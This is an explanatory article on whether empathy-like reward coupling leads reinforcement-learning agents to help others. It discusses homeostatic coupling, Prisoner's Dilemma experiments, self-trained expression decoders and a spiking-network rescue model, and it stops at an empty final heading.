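# Empathy in reinforcement-learning agents and whether it leads them to help

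## What do empathy and helping mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. An ordinary agent pursues only its own reward, so it has no reason to help others unless helping increases that reward. Some researchers have therefore given agents an artificial counterpart of empathy, in which the agent estimates another's condition or its own reward changes with that condition. They then test whether the agent helps. Most of this work uses small simulated worlds, some with only four possible situations, and terms borrowed from psychology have narrower meanings there than in ordinary speech.

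### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is usually described as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the loop with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. The robot has to learn from the rewards alone when searching on a low battery is too risky.

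A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to increase total reward. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, reward indicates what is good immediately and value indicates what is good in the long run. The two can conflict. For example, going home to recharge earns the robot no immediate reward, but it leads to a state from which the robot can safely search again.

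The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its size when γ is 0.9, and about a tenth of one per cent when γ is 0.5. Engineers commonly pick a value close to 1, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), so that the agent gives future rewards substantial weight. If helping reduces the agent's reward now and a healthy partner makes up the loss much later, an agent with a small γ will rarely help, however much it knows about the partner.

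Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. A designer who gives an agent an empathic reward has therefore given it a different task, and the agent has not itself decided to care about anyone.

Learning is harder when several agents learn at once. The reward for an action then depends on what the other agents do, and because they keep revising their policies, an action that used to work may stop working. Each agent also has more trouble telling whose action produced a result. The agents' rewards may coincide, as in a team of warehouse robots with a common score, or oppose each other, as in chess. Empathy matters most between these extremes, where the agents' interests only partly overlap. An example is the sequential social dilemma, a game of many steps in which all the agents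 end up worse off if each does what is best for itself than if they cooperate.

### Three things that go by the name of empathy

Psychologists do not agree on what empathy covers, but they commonly divide it into three parts. *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20* (Lanfranchi, Dervy and Angeard, 2026) defines cognitive empathy as taking another's perspective and working out their state of mind, affective empathy as emotional arousal in response to another's emotion, and empathic concern as the drive to do something for them. In the paper's experiment, a character who prefers either chocolate or green beans picks a box while blindfolded and finds one or the other inside. A child who loves chocolate has to work out that a character who loves green beans will be happy with the beans.

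Suppose a boy at a party hopes for chocolate but opens a box of green beans. His cousin knows what he wanted and infers that he is disappointed, but she feels nothing and keeps eating her own chocolate. She has only cognitive empathy. A baby hears him cry and starts crying too, without knowing what is wrong. This is emotional contagion, the most primitive form of affective empathy. His aunt feels empathic concern. She is cheerful herself, but she wants him to have a better afternoon, so she fetches him some chocolate. Her concern depends on at least a rough estimate of what is wrong, but she need not share the boy's misery. *Empathy During Crises*, a study of attitudes towards refugees, also says that concern does not necessarily involve sharing the emotion, and reports that earlier psychological research found that concern promotes helping.

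Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, analysed 7,343 short surveys that 246 American adults answered on their phones during an ordinary week. They treat emotion sharing, perspective taking and compassion as parts of one construct that tend to occur together but can be told apart. They keep personal distress, a self-focused anxiety at another's suffering, separate from all three. Clinical evidence also supports dividing empathy into parts. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review of drug, brain-stimulation and behavioural treatments, states that affective and cognitive empathy can each be selectively impaired or enhanced. Researchers still disagree about where the boundaries lie. Lanfranchi and colleagues mention a recent taxonomy that reserves "empathy" for experiencing another's feeling while keeping self and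 other distinct, and moves most of cognitive empathy under a different heading.

The meaning of "empathy" also varies across simulations, and the distinctions used for people don't carry over exactly. In a person, feeling bad for someone and wanting to do something about it can occur separately. A reward-maximising agent learns to avoid whatever lowers its reward, so sharing another's bad state gives it a motive to avoid that state, though not necessarily by helping the other. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) use "affective empathy" to mean that a partner's need for food counts as part of the agent's own need. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) include an "empathy parameter", but they state that it implements only empathic concern, not emotion sharing or contagion.

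In both cases, a number called the other-regarding weight sets how much another's outcome counts in the agent's objective. The two papers use different scales, which are easy to confuse. Albarracin and colleagues divide a total weight of 1, giving λ to the partner and 1 − λ to the agent, so λ = 0.5 treats the two alike. Yoshida and Man give the agent's own need full weight and add the partner's need multiplied by w. Their setting of w = 0.5 gives the partner half as much weight as the agent, which is equivalent to λ = 1/3.

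### What stands in for feeling

Every such simulation needs something to represent affect, meaning how good or bad an internal state is for the agent. Yoshida and Man use an energy level. In their simplest world, it is either High or Low. In a larger one, it is a number that falls as the agent burns energy and rises when the agent eats, and the run ends if the number strays too far from its target value of zero. Other designs use a pain signal or a value estimate, which is the agent's forecast of future reward. Some of Yoshida and Man's experiments also represent the outward expression of affect. In these, a fixed network, identical in both agents, turns the energy level into an expression vector of five numbers that the other agent can see, like a facial expression.

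None of this shows that the agent feels anything. The experiments compare how agents behave under different reward functions. Sutton and Barto, in *Introduction*, liken reward to pleasure and pain, but only as an analogy. Nobody thinks the can-collecting robot suffers when it receives a reward of −3 because its battery has died. When Yoshida and Man write of a partner's "distress", they mean how far a variable is from its preferred value. A program can learn to reduce that distance, in itself or in another program, whether or not either program feels anything.

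### Who pays and who gains

Words like "helping" and "altruism" make it easy to read too much into what a program does, so they need definitions that someone can check against a log of actions and rewards. Helping is an action that improves another agent's state but lowers the helper's own separate reward, meaning its reward without any term the designer added for the other agent. The definition uses the separate reward because once a partner's hunger is part of an agent's objective, feeding the partner can raise the agent's total score, which hides the loss.

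Yoshida and Man's food-sharing world gives a clear example of helping. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and at each step High energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. Passing food to a Low Partner is helping because the Partner recovers while the Possessor gives up a meal. If the Possessor is already hungry, it stays hungry, and otherwise it runs a ten per cent risk of hunger that eating would have removed. Passing food to a High Partner requires the same sacrifice but achieves far less, so counting every pass overstates the help. Yoshida and Man also count the passes made while the Partner is Low. Their baseline is a Possessor that regulates only its own energy, so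 to show that a form of empathy produces helping, one must show that a Possessor with it helps more than this baseline does.

Altruism is helping that leaves the helper worse off even after all the later consequences are counted. To test for it, one would add up the helper's separate reward over the whole run and compare it with what a purely self-interested agent would have earned in the same position with the same partner. If the helper earned at least as much, its helping was not altruistic, because later rewards made up for what it gave up.

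Cooperation is joint behaviour that leaves the agents together better off than if each had followed its own interest. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Albarracin and colleagues use, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the partner does, a player who cooperates gets 1 or 2 points fewer in that round than by defecting and gives the partner 3 or 4 more, so each cooperative move counts as help. Yet if the game repeats, two selfish players who each expect the other to return cooperation may settle into cooperating and earn 3 points each per round, without either being altruistic.

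Group totals can also obscure which agents lost out. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trains agents in games where one of them has to pull a lever that lowers its own reward, or clean a river, before the others can benefit. The most productive arrangements often left one agent with almost nothing. The paper therefore reports the return of the worst-off agent and Nash welfare alongside the collective return. Nash welfare is based on the product of the agents' returns, so it drops sharply when any one of them is close to zero.

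Exploitation is a lasting pattern in which one agent gains at another's expense, so a single lopsided round does not qualify. Albarracin and colleagues track two gaps between partners over 100 rounds: the difference in how often each cooperates and the difference in their average payoffs. The gaps are largest when one agent always cooperates and the other always defects, reaching 1 in cooperation and 5 points a round in payoff. The study compares an empathic agent (λ = 0.6) with two agents that give the partner's payoff no weight. One uses a fixed model of its partner, and the other learns about its partner during play, with the same machinery as the empathic agent. If the second cooperated as readily as the empathic agent, the cause would be better prediction rather than concern for the partner.

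### Estimating and caring

In a simulation, every agent's reward is a number in the computer's memory, so a designer can simply add the partner's reward to the agent's own and train as usual. Researchers have built several versions of this. Some agents gain reward when the average outcome of the others rises, some are rewarded for keeping a fixed ratio between their own outcome and the others', and some lose reward whenever they fall behind the others or get ahead of them. Terms like these, which make an agent's objective depend on how other agents are doing, are called social preferences.

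Mohamed and colleagues object that such designs give an agent a motive to help but don't require it to understand its partner. Rewards are private. People do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else, and there is no reason for self-driving cars from different manufacturers to share their objectives. An agent that reads its partner's reward doesn't have to work out how its partner is doing, so its success is no evidence that it could succeed without that access.

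In their own design, each agent learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applies that prediction to what it sees the others do. This can roughly recover what the others earned if all the agents have the same reward function. Otherwise, it estimates what the first agent would have earned in the other's place, much as a chocolate lover might pity a friend who wanted green beans and got them. The agents also still have some privileged access, since during training each one receives the others' observations and actions, which is more than a person learns by watching a stranger.

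The evidence on empathic agents depends on how the agent estimates the other's state and what makes that estimate affect its choices. The agent may read the true value from the simulator, decode it from outward signs, or infer it using a model of itself. But an agent can predict its partner perfectly and still give the partner's welfare no weight when it chooses. Psychologists call such understanding "dark" empathy when it serves manipulation. Conversely, in one of Yoshida and Man's conditions, the Partner's energy counts toward the Possessor's reward even though the Possessor cannot observe it. Yoshida and Man, like Albarracin and colleagues, set the weight on the partner's welfare in advance and keep it fixed. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can therefore show what regard for another does, but not where it comes from.

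## Is it enough to see that another agent is in need?

An agent can observe that its partner is hungry and still have no reason to feed it. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) trained some agents that could observe a partner's energy level and others whose own reward depended on it. In both the December 2024 workshop version and the extended version of June 2025, agents learned to help only if their reward depended on the partner's condition.

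### Reward as the relief of a need

In most reinforcement learning, the designer decides which outcomes bring reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning instead calculates reward from the condition of a simulated body. The body has one or more internal variables, such as energy or temperature, and each variable has a set point, the value that is best for the body. The drive, D, measures how far the variables are from their set points. The agent earns reward when its drive falls:

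r_t+1 = β(D_t − D_t+1)

Here D_t is the drive before a step, D_t+1 is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant that scales the reward.

Suppose the set point for energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a meal adds 0.1 to energy. An agent at −0.3 that eats a meal moves to −0.2. Its drive falls from 0.09 to 0.04, so it earns a reward of 5. If the agent eats the same meal when its energy is at 0, its drive rises to 0.01 and its reward is −1. The reward for eating therefore depends on how hungry the agent is, and it is negative when the agent overeats.

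Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that maximising the discounted sum of these rewards is mathematically equivalent to minimising the discounted sum of future drives, so the agent learns to keep its body close to the set point over the long run. This requires a discount factor (γ) below 1, and Yoshida and Man set it to 0.99. Without discounting, the intermediate terms would cancel, since (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) = D₀ − D₂. An agent that went hungry for a thousand steps and ate at the last moment would then score as well as one that had been comfortable throughout.

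Because the agent looks ahead, it can act before a need arises. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each exposure to cold and learns to start shivering at the bell. The agent can also accept a temporary rise in drive if a larger fall will follow.

### From monkeys behind a mesh to a food-sharing world

The design comes from an experiment in *Food transfers through mesh in brown capuchins* (De Waal, 1997), which put pairs of these monkeys in a test chamber with a mesh between them. One monkey received cucumber for 20 minutes, and then the other received apple. The monkey without food could get some only through the mesh, so it was hard for that monkey to take food by force.

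The monkeys often got food from each other, but the owner rarely handed it over. De Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, reports that the 1997 study recorded 9,896 food interactions and that active giving made up only 0.3 per cent of the transfers. Usually the owner sat near the mesh and let the other monkey take pieces the owner was holding or had dropped. In the 2000 study, monkeys carried large pieces of food to the mesh most often when the other side was empty. The study also tested 16 pairs of females six times each and found that when one female shared more in a given test, the other tended to share more in return.

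Yoshida and Man kept the layout of this experiment but changed the behaviour it allows. In their simulation, the Possessor can share food only by choosing to pass it, and the Partner can neither take food nor repay the favour. This leaves out tolerance and reciprocity, which account for much of the monkeys' sharing.

It also remains unclear whether capuchins respond to a partner's need. An earlier study by Hattori and colleagues found that they shared less with a partner they had just seen eating. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025) tried to confirm this in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, using twelve pairings of monkeys and 278 test sessions. The partner first received banana, carrot or nothing, either in view of the other monkey or hidden from it. The other monkey then received apple that it could share. Seeing the partner eat or go without had no effect on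 how much it shared. The monkeys seemed aware that their partners were eating, but they may not have inferred anything about hunger, or they may have inferred it and not cared. A simulation can separate these possibilities because the designer controls both what the agent observes and what it is rewarded for.

### Four versions of the Possessor

In the food-sharing world, Yoshida and Man calculate an agent's drive as the negative natural logarithm of the preferred probability of its energy state. That probability is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, so the drive is 0.051 when an agent is High and 2.996 when it is Low. The episode ends and the world resets if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

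In the "none" condition, the Possessor observes only its own energy and regulates only its own drive. The "cognitive" condition adds the Partner's energy to what it observes but leaves the reward unchanged. In the "affective" condition, the Possessor cannot see the Partner's energy, but it minimises a coupled drive:

D = D_possessor + w·D_partner

with w = 0.5. The "full" condition combines the coupled drive with sight of the Partner's energy. The Possessor's policy is a small neural network with a memory, so it can in principle take account of what it did on earlier steps.

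Yoshida and Man trained each version 20 times. In the none and cognitive conditions, the Possessor rarely passed food and episodes stayed short throughout training. A Partner that never receives food should last about 15 steps on average. It should last ten steps if it starts Low and about twenty if it starts High, because it takes ten steps on average to become Low. In the affective and full conditions, both agents stayed alive for long stretches, in episodes capped at 2,000 steps.

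The affective Possessor could not tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food often and supplied more than the Partner needed, whereas the full Possessor learned to pass when the Partner was Low. Counting only the passes made while the Partner was Low understates the affective Possessor's help, giving it about the same score as the selfish Possessors. Yoshida and Man attribute this to a lack of opportunity, because a Partner fed so often is seldom Low. Episode length and the share of time the Partner spends Low are better evidence of helping because they also reflect food passed before the Partner gets hungry.

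### When passing food pays

Yoshida and Man tested only one positive weight, w = 0.5. They did not calculate which other weights would have produced helping, but their published numbers are enough to do so. The gap between the Low and High drives is 2.996 − 0.051, or about 2.944. A High agent that gets no food has a one in ten chance of becoming Low, so missing a meal raises its expected drive by 0.294. A Low agent that misses a meal loses a guaranteed reduction of 2.944. The table compares passing with eating over a single step, leaving out the scaling constant β.

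| Possessor | Partner | Expected cost to Possessor of passing | Expected benefit to Partner, before weighting | Passing pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.294 | 2.944 | w > 0.1 |
| Low | Low | 2.944 | 2.944 | w > 1 |
| High | High | 0.294 | 0.294 | w > 1 |
| Low | High | 2.944 | 0.294 | w > 10 |

At w = 0.5, a Possessor that can see both energy levels should pass only when it is High and the Partner is Low. The weighted benefit is then 1.472, five times the loss from passing. If both are Low, the Possessor should eat first and feed the Partner on the next step.

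Over a longer period, even less concern is enough. Once fed, the Partner stays High for ten steps on average, whereas a Possessor that becomes Low after passing can eat on the next step. With γ = 0.99, any weight above about 0.011 makes some passing worthwhile. The weight that Yoshida and Man chose is more than forty times as large, so their experiment does not show how an agent behaves when its concern for the partner is only just strong enough to matter.

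The same arithmetic explains the indiscriminate feeding. A Possessor that cannot see the Partner does best over the long run by passing food about every second step and eating in between, which leaves each agent Low about 5 per cent of the time. A Possessor that can see the Partner needs to pass food only about once in eleven steps. It is then Low less than 1 per cent of the time, but the Partner is Low about 9 per cent of the time, because the Possessor waits until the Partner is hungry before passing food. This timing is more efficient for the Possessor, whose objective weights its own hunger twice as heavily as the Partner's, but it leaves the Partner hungry slightly more often. These figures assume perfect learning, which the trained agents may not have achieved, but they fit the observation that the affective Possessor's Partner was seldom Low.

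### Is the result more than a restatement of the reward?

Seeing that another agent is in need is largely not enough, judging by the comparison between the cognitive and affective conditions. A Possessor that regulates only its own energy always does better by eating, whatever the Partner's state, as Yoshida and Man point out from a diagram of all the possible transitions. The Partner's energy doesn't affect the cognitive Possessor's reward, either now or later, so a good learner will ignore it. If this Possessor had learned to share, the natural explanation would have been a failure of training.

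The positive result is nearly as predictable. With the coupled drive, the reward becomes

r_t+1 = β(D_possessor,t − D_possessor,t+1) + βw(D_partner,t − D_partner,t+1)

The second term is w times the reward that the Partner would earn by regulating its own body. This form of coupling is therefore a social preference like those that other researchers use without referring to bodies. Yoshida and Man describe the Possessor's internal state as coupled to the Partner's, but the Partner's hunger changes only the Possessor's reward, not its energy.

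The affective and full conditions use the same reward and differ only in what the Possessor can observe, so comparing them isolates the effect of observation. The experiments show that an agent with a reason to help times its help better when it can observe the Partner's energy. They also show that an agent can learn to help a partner whose condition it never sees. This is possible because the learning algorithm receives the coupled reward, even though the policy does not receive the Partner's energy as an input.

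Yoshida and Man conclude that agents motivated by self-regulation need an additional coupling mechanism before prosocial behaviour can arise. This holds in the food-sharing world, where the Partner cannot act and so cannot return help, but it is too strong as a general claim. Where partners can help each other, even a selfish agent may learn to help, and knowing what its partner needs could be useful. Yoshida and Man's finding has a parallel in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Albarracin and colleagues, where agents that predict their partner's behaviour but give its payoff no weight do not cooperate.

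### Does a selfish agent lose anything when the Partner starves?

If the Partner's death ends the episode for both agents, even a selfish Possessor might benefit from keeping the Partner alive. Any helping in the affective condition could then be partly self-preservation.

The reward calculation removes this motive. The Possessor receives no reward after the episode ends, but it also receives none while its drive stays constant, because reward depends on changes in drive. Ending the episode is therefore worth as much to the agent as continuing forever with its drive unchanged. A selfish Possessor that always eats becomes High after its first meal and stays High, so its reward from then on is zero whether the Partner lives or dies. This holds as long as the learning algorithm counts no reward from the next episode, which is the usual practice.

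If the Possessor had instead received one point for each step it survived, it would have collected about 15 points by letting the Partner starve and could have collected up to 2,000 by sharing. A purely selfish agent would then have learned to feed the Partner, and an observer might have mistaken this for concern.

This problem arises in the game used for an earlier model that combined bodily needs with empathy. *A Computational Model for Simulation of Moral Behavior* (Eliott and Ribeiro, 2014) proposes MultiA, an architecture that translates an agent's sensory information into homeostatic variables and artificial emotions. One neural network, loosely modelled on mirror neurons, estimates a neighbour's well-being. The estimate feeds an artificial emotion of sympathy and then a feeling of empathy, which contributes to the agent's own well-being. The agent learns which actions raise its own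 well-being, so their effect on the neighbour influences its choices. Eliott and Ribeiro wanted cooperation to be selective, so that even a "moral" agent may refuse to cooperate with a neighbour that constantly defects.

The 2014 paper proposes testing MultiA in a networked version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that eliminates any agent receiving too little cooperation from its neighbours. Each elimination can trigger others. An agent that defects can therefore destroy the neighbours it depends on, and earlier work on the game suggested that rational agents could survive and profit by cooperating. Cooperation alone would not be enough to show that empathy was responsible. That would require comparing MultiA with an equally capable agent that had no empathy. The paper describes the design and hypotheses but reports no results.

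### What the mobile worlds add

Yoshida and Man's two larger worlds require the agent to learn a sequence of actions. The first is a row of five cells, with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left. To help, the Possessor has to pick up food, carry it four cells and give it to the Partner. Energy is now continuous, falling by 0.003 at each step and rising by 0.1 with a meal. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

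Over 20 runs per condition, episodes were again short in the "none" and "cognitive" conditions, and helping appeared only with coupling. In later runs, the Possessor had to read the Partner's energy from its outward expression. Episodes in the cognitive condition then averaged between 295 and 368 steps. This is about what one would expect if the Partner received almost nothing, since a Partner that starts at the set point and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps.

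The continuous energy level also makes timing more important. A meal lowers the Partner's drive by 0.13 when its energy is −0.7 but by only 0.01 at −0.1, and at 0 it raises the drive. The affective Possessor could not see these differences and fed the Partner at widely varying energy levels, so the Partner's drive also varied widely.

However, helping takes little time or energy in this world. A full trip to deliver food, including the walk back and the next pickup, takes about ten steps and lowers the Possessor's energy by 0.03. Each agent needs a meal only about every 33 steps and the food source does not run out, so the Possessor has plenty of time to feed both of them. The experiment therefore shows that a coupled agent can learn to deliver food over several steps, but it doesn't test whether the agent would accept serious hunger to keep its partner alive.

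In the second mobile world, a two-dimensional field, both agents can move and can collect, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other to bring it food. While both can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of a disabling accident that drops its energy to −0.7. Helping also appeared here with coupling. In one recorded example, an agent collects a pellet and brings it to its immobile partner, which then starts moving again.

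In this world, the chance of needing rescue later gives a selfish agent no reason to help its partner. Accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent is safe from them while its partner is disabled. If it leaves the partner to starve, the episode ends before it can need help itself, and with its own energy near the set point, it loses almost nothing. If it rescues the partner, it exposes itself to accidents again. The none and cognitive agents did not help, but for these reasons that is no evidence that selfish agents would fail to help if each one's survival really depended on the other's.

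The two agents in the field also share one neural network and learn from each other's experience. Each agent's partner always follows the same rules as the agent does, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a coupled agent met a selfish one. The result held when the world changed from four possible situations to a continuous field, but in all three worlds the partner's needs have the same form as the agent's own, and the simulator provides accurate readings of them.

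### Coupling without a guarantee of help

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the comparison with a hand-designed controller that plans ahead but does not learn. The controller scores each possible plan by the agent's own predicted internal state. The calculation of that state includes the partner's distress, weighted by λ, which plays the same role as Yoshida and Man's w. Sanyal also let the agent's episode continue after the partner died, to rule out the hidden incentive discussed above.

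In Sanyal's one-step food-sharing task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. The possessor passes the food only when λ, the weight it gives to the partner's distress, is above about 0.91. The one-step calculation for a High Possessor in Yoshida and Man's world gives a threshold of 0.1, which is far lower because that helper gives up less. Yoshida and Man's High Possessor runs a small risk of hunger, whereas passing in Sanyal's task leaves the possessor at 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner at 0.44 instead of 0.19. The helper loses as much energy as the partner gains, so it has to value the partner's distress almost as highly as its own before it passes. A given weight therefore doesn't indicate a fixed degree of concern, because the behaviour it produces depends on how much the helper gives up.

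Sanyal's second task is a corridor in which the possessor must fetch food from one end and carry it past a hazard to the partner at the other. Access to the partner's state again changed nothing without coupling. With coupling, the possessor delivered the food at step 9 of 18. Coupling raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the possessor's from 0.745 to 0.605.

When Sanyal then disabled the coupling but left the planner and the available actions intact, the possessor no longer helped. Nor did it help when he fed the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy. These interventions confirm that, at least in this controller, the possessor was responding to the partner's actual condition. The system is deterministic, though, so the 64 repetitions of each condition produced identical results and don't show how reliably a learning agent would find the same behaviour.

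Sanyal argues that the coupling is more than a renamed social bonus, because the objective has no separate term for the partner's welfare. But the score includes a penalty for "body-budget error", which the controller computes as the agent's own distress plus λ times the partner's. The partner's distress therefore lowers the agent's score, much as it would with an explicit welfare term. The distinction describes where the signal enters the controller and matters less for what the agent is trying to achieve. Sanyal concedes that setting λ to zero removes the only path by which information about the partner could affect the score, so the experiment cannot show that observation would be useless in a richer system.

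He also varied how quickly the agents used up energy and how much they gained from food. Under the lowest metabolic load, the possessor helped at every positive weight he tried, from 0.25 to 1. Under medium and high load, it did not help at any of these weights, even when the partner's distress counted as much as its own.

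## How can an agent read another's state from its outward expression?

In most of the experiments described so far, the simulator gives the agent its partner's energy level. People and animals have only outward signs to go by, such as a face or a cry. An agent could learn to read these signs from many expressions, each labelled with the state that caused it, but outside a simulator nobody supplies the labels. The agent can instead get labelled examples from itself, by sensing its own hunger or damage and observing how it looks at the time. Once it has learned which of its inner states go with which outward signs, it can infer another agent's state from the same signs. This works only if the two agents express their states in similar ways.

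### A decoder trained on oneself

In 2024, Yoshida and Man suggested that future agents might infer a partner's state from its emotional behaviour, and they built such agents for the 2025 version of their work. An encoder, which is a fixed network with random weights, turns each agent's energy level into an expression made of five numbers. Both agents have the same encoder, so their expressions match whenever their energy levels are equal.

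The Possessor trains a second network to recover energy from expression. This is the self-decoder. While the Possessor learns to act, it records its own energy s and its own expression v, and it adjusts the decoder to reduce the average squared error over a batch of N examples:

J = (1/N) Σ (dec(v_n) − s_n)²

If the Possessor's energy is −0.4 and the decoder returns −0.1, that example adds 0.09 to the sum. None of the examples comes from the Partner.

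The Possessor estimates the Partner's state by passing the Partner's expression through the same decoder. If the decoder returns −0.4, the Partner's estimated drive is the square of that, 0.16. With w = 0.5, the Possessor adds 0.08 to its own drive. This is the same homeostatic coupling as in the previous section, but with an estimate in place of the true value.

Yoshida and Man tried this in the food-sharing world and in the row of five cells, with 20 runs per condition. In both worlds, Possessors again learned to help only in the conditions with coupling. In the row of cells, they also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to find out what it contributes. They left the decoder untrained, with its random starting weights, in half of the conditions. The table gives the average episode length in steps, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

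| What the Possessor observes of the Partner | Partner's estimated drive in reward? | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw expression | No | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded energy | No | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Nothing | Yes | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Raw expression | Yes | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Decoded energy | Yes | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

With a trained decoder, episodes last six to eight times as long with coupling as without it.

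It makes little difference whether a coupled Possessor observes the raw expression or the decoded energy, because its policy network can learn how to respond to each expression. But it learns this from reward, which depends on the decoder's estimate of the Partner's drive, so a bad decoder distorts the reward from which the Possessor learns everything else. When the Possessor could observe its Partner, training the decoder more than doubled the length of episodes, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The intervals overlap too much to establish a benefit when the Possessor observed nothing of the Partner (1,589 to 2,705 steps with training and 833 to 2,423 without it).

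### Why did an untrained decoder produce some helping?

Coupled Possessors kept the pair alive for well over 1,000 steps on average even with an untrained decoder, which contains no information about hunger. Yoshida and Man did not expect this result. They found nothing similar in the food-sharing world, where energy is only High or Low, and suggest that the continuous energy level may be the cause. They leave a fuller explanation to further experiments.

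The structure of the networks suggests an explanation. Each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. If the networks contain no constant offsets, doubling the energy level therefore doubles the expression, which in turn doubles the decoder's output. For a hungry Partner with energy s, a random encoder followed by a random decoder returns c|s|, where c is a constant that depends on the random weights. The estimated drive is then c²s², which is c² times the true drive, so it rises and falls with the Partner's hunger but on the wrong scale. The effect is the same as changing the Possessor's other-regarding weight from w to wc².

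Whether the Possessor helps would then depend on the value c happens to take. It learns to feed the Partner if c is large enough, but acts much like an uncoupled agent if c is close to zero. Most networks include constant offsets, which would also shift the energy level at which the Partner seems best off. A large enough shift would reward the Possessor for letting the Partner starve.

The wide intervals fit this account. An interval of ±802 over 20 runs implies a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps, more than the average of 1,125, as one would expect if most runs ended early and a few lasted very long. The account is still a conjecture, because Yoshida and Man published averages, not individual runs.

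The ablation also shows that long survival is weak evidence of accurate reading. A Possessor can keep its Partner alive even when its estimate is badly wrong in scale, as long as the estimate moves in the right direction. Comparing the decoded energy with the Partner's true energy would test accuracy more directly.

### Learning which colour goes with pain

Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) model the same idea more closely on the brain in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*. Their agent has a spiking neural network, in which each unit builds up charge from its inputs and fires a brief pulse when the charge crosses a threshold. The timing of the pulses determines how the connections between units change.

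This model defines pain as an error in an agent's prediction of its own movement. Agent A moves around a grid and predicts its next position from each command it gives. If it hits a dangerous object, its movement becomes faulty, so a command to go right may take it left. The model adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual coordinates, and any total above zero counts as pain. Feng and colleagues give all positive totals the same value, so pain is either on or off. In one recorded run, agent A hit the object at step 19 and recovered at step 82, when it entered a safe zone.

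When agent A is in pain, 20 of its 40 emotion neurons fire. These activate motor neurons that turn the agent from green to red, which is its equivalent of a cry or a grimace. Agent A can see its own colour, so perception neurons for red start firing 200 milliseconds after the motor neurons do. The motor neurons are still active at that point, and the overlap strengthens the connections from perception to motor neurons through a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity:

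Δw = A₊ exp(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0

Here Δw is the change in the connection's strength, and Δt is the sending neuron's firing time minus the receiving neuron's. Feng and colleagues set A₊ to 0.25, A₋ to 0.01 and τ to 10 milliseconds. If a perception neuron fires 5 milliseconds before a motor neuron, the connection grows by about 0.15. If it fires 5 milliseconds after, the connection shrinks by only 0.006. Neurons that keep firing together therefore become strongly connected.

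After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red activates some of the motor neurons that turn agent A red. These neurons now behave like mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it sees another do it. The activity then travels back to the pain neurons. Feng and colleagues set the connections between emotion and motor neurons in advance, reasoning that heredity determines how emotions show. Agent A therefore learns to recognise the outward sign of pain, but the link from that sign to pain is partly built in, whereas Yoshida and Man's decoder has to learn the whole link from outward sign to internal state.

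The network also separates the agent's own pain from another's. Agent A needs a second group of motor neurons to change colour, and seeing red inhibits them. So when another agent turns red, agent A's pain neurons fire but it stays green.

In the rescue task, agent B wanders in a danger zone, hits the object and turns red. Agent A is in the safe zone, where a switch opens a passage between the two zones. At first, agent A touches the switch by accident, and agent B escapes, recovers and turns green. The pain neurons in agent A then stop firing. This relief serves as a reward in the model, so agent A learns to go straight to the switch. The design follows an experiment in which rats learned to free companions from a container.

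The rescue shows that the whole chain can work, from agent A's own injury to its response to agent B's. Feng and colleagues report no success rates and no comparison with an agent that lacks shared pain. Agent A also has no other task in the safe zone, so it gives up little by going to the switch.

### When rescue delays the agent's own task

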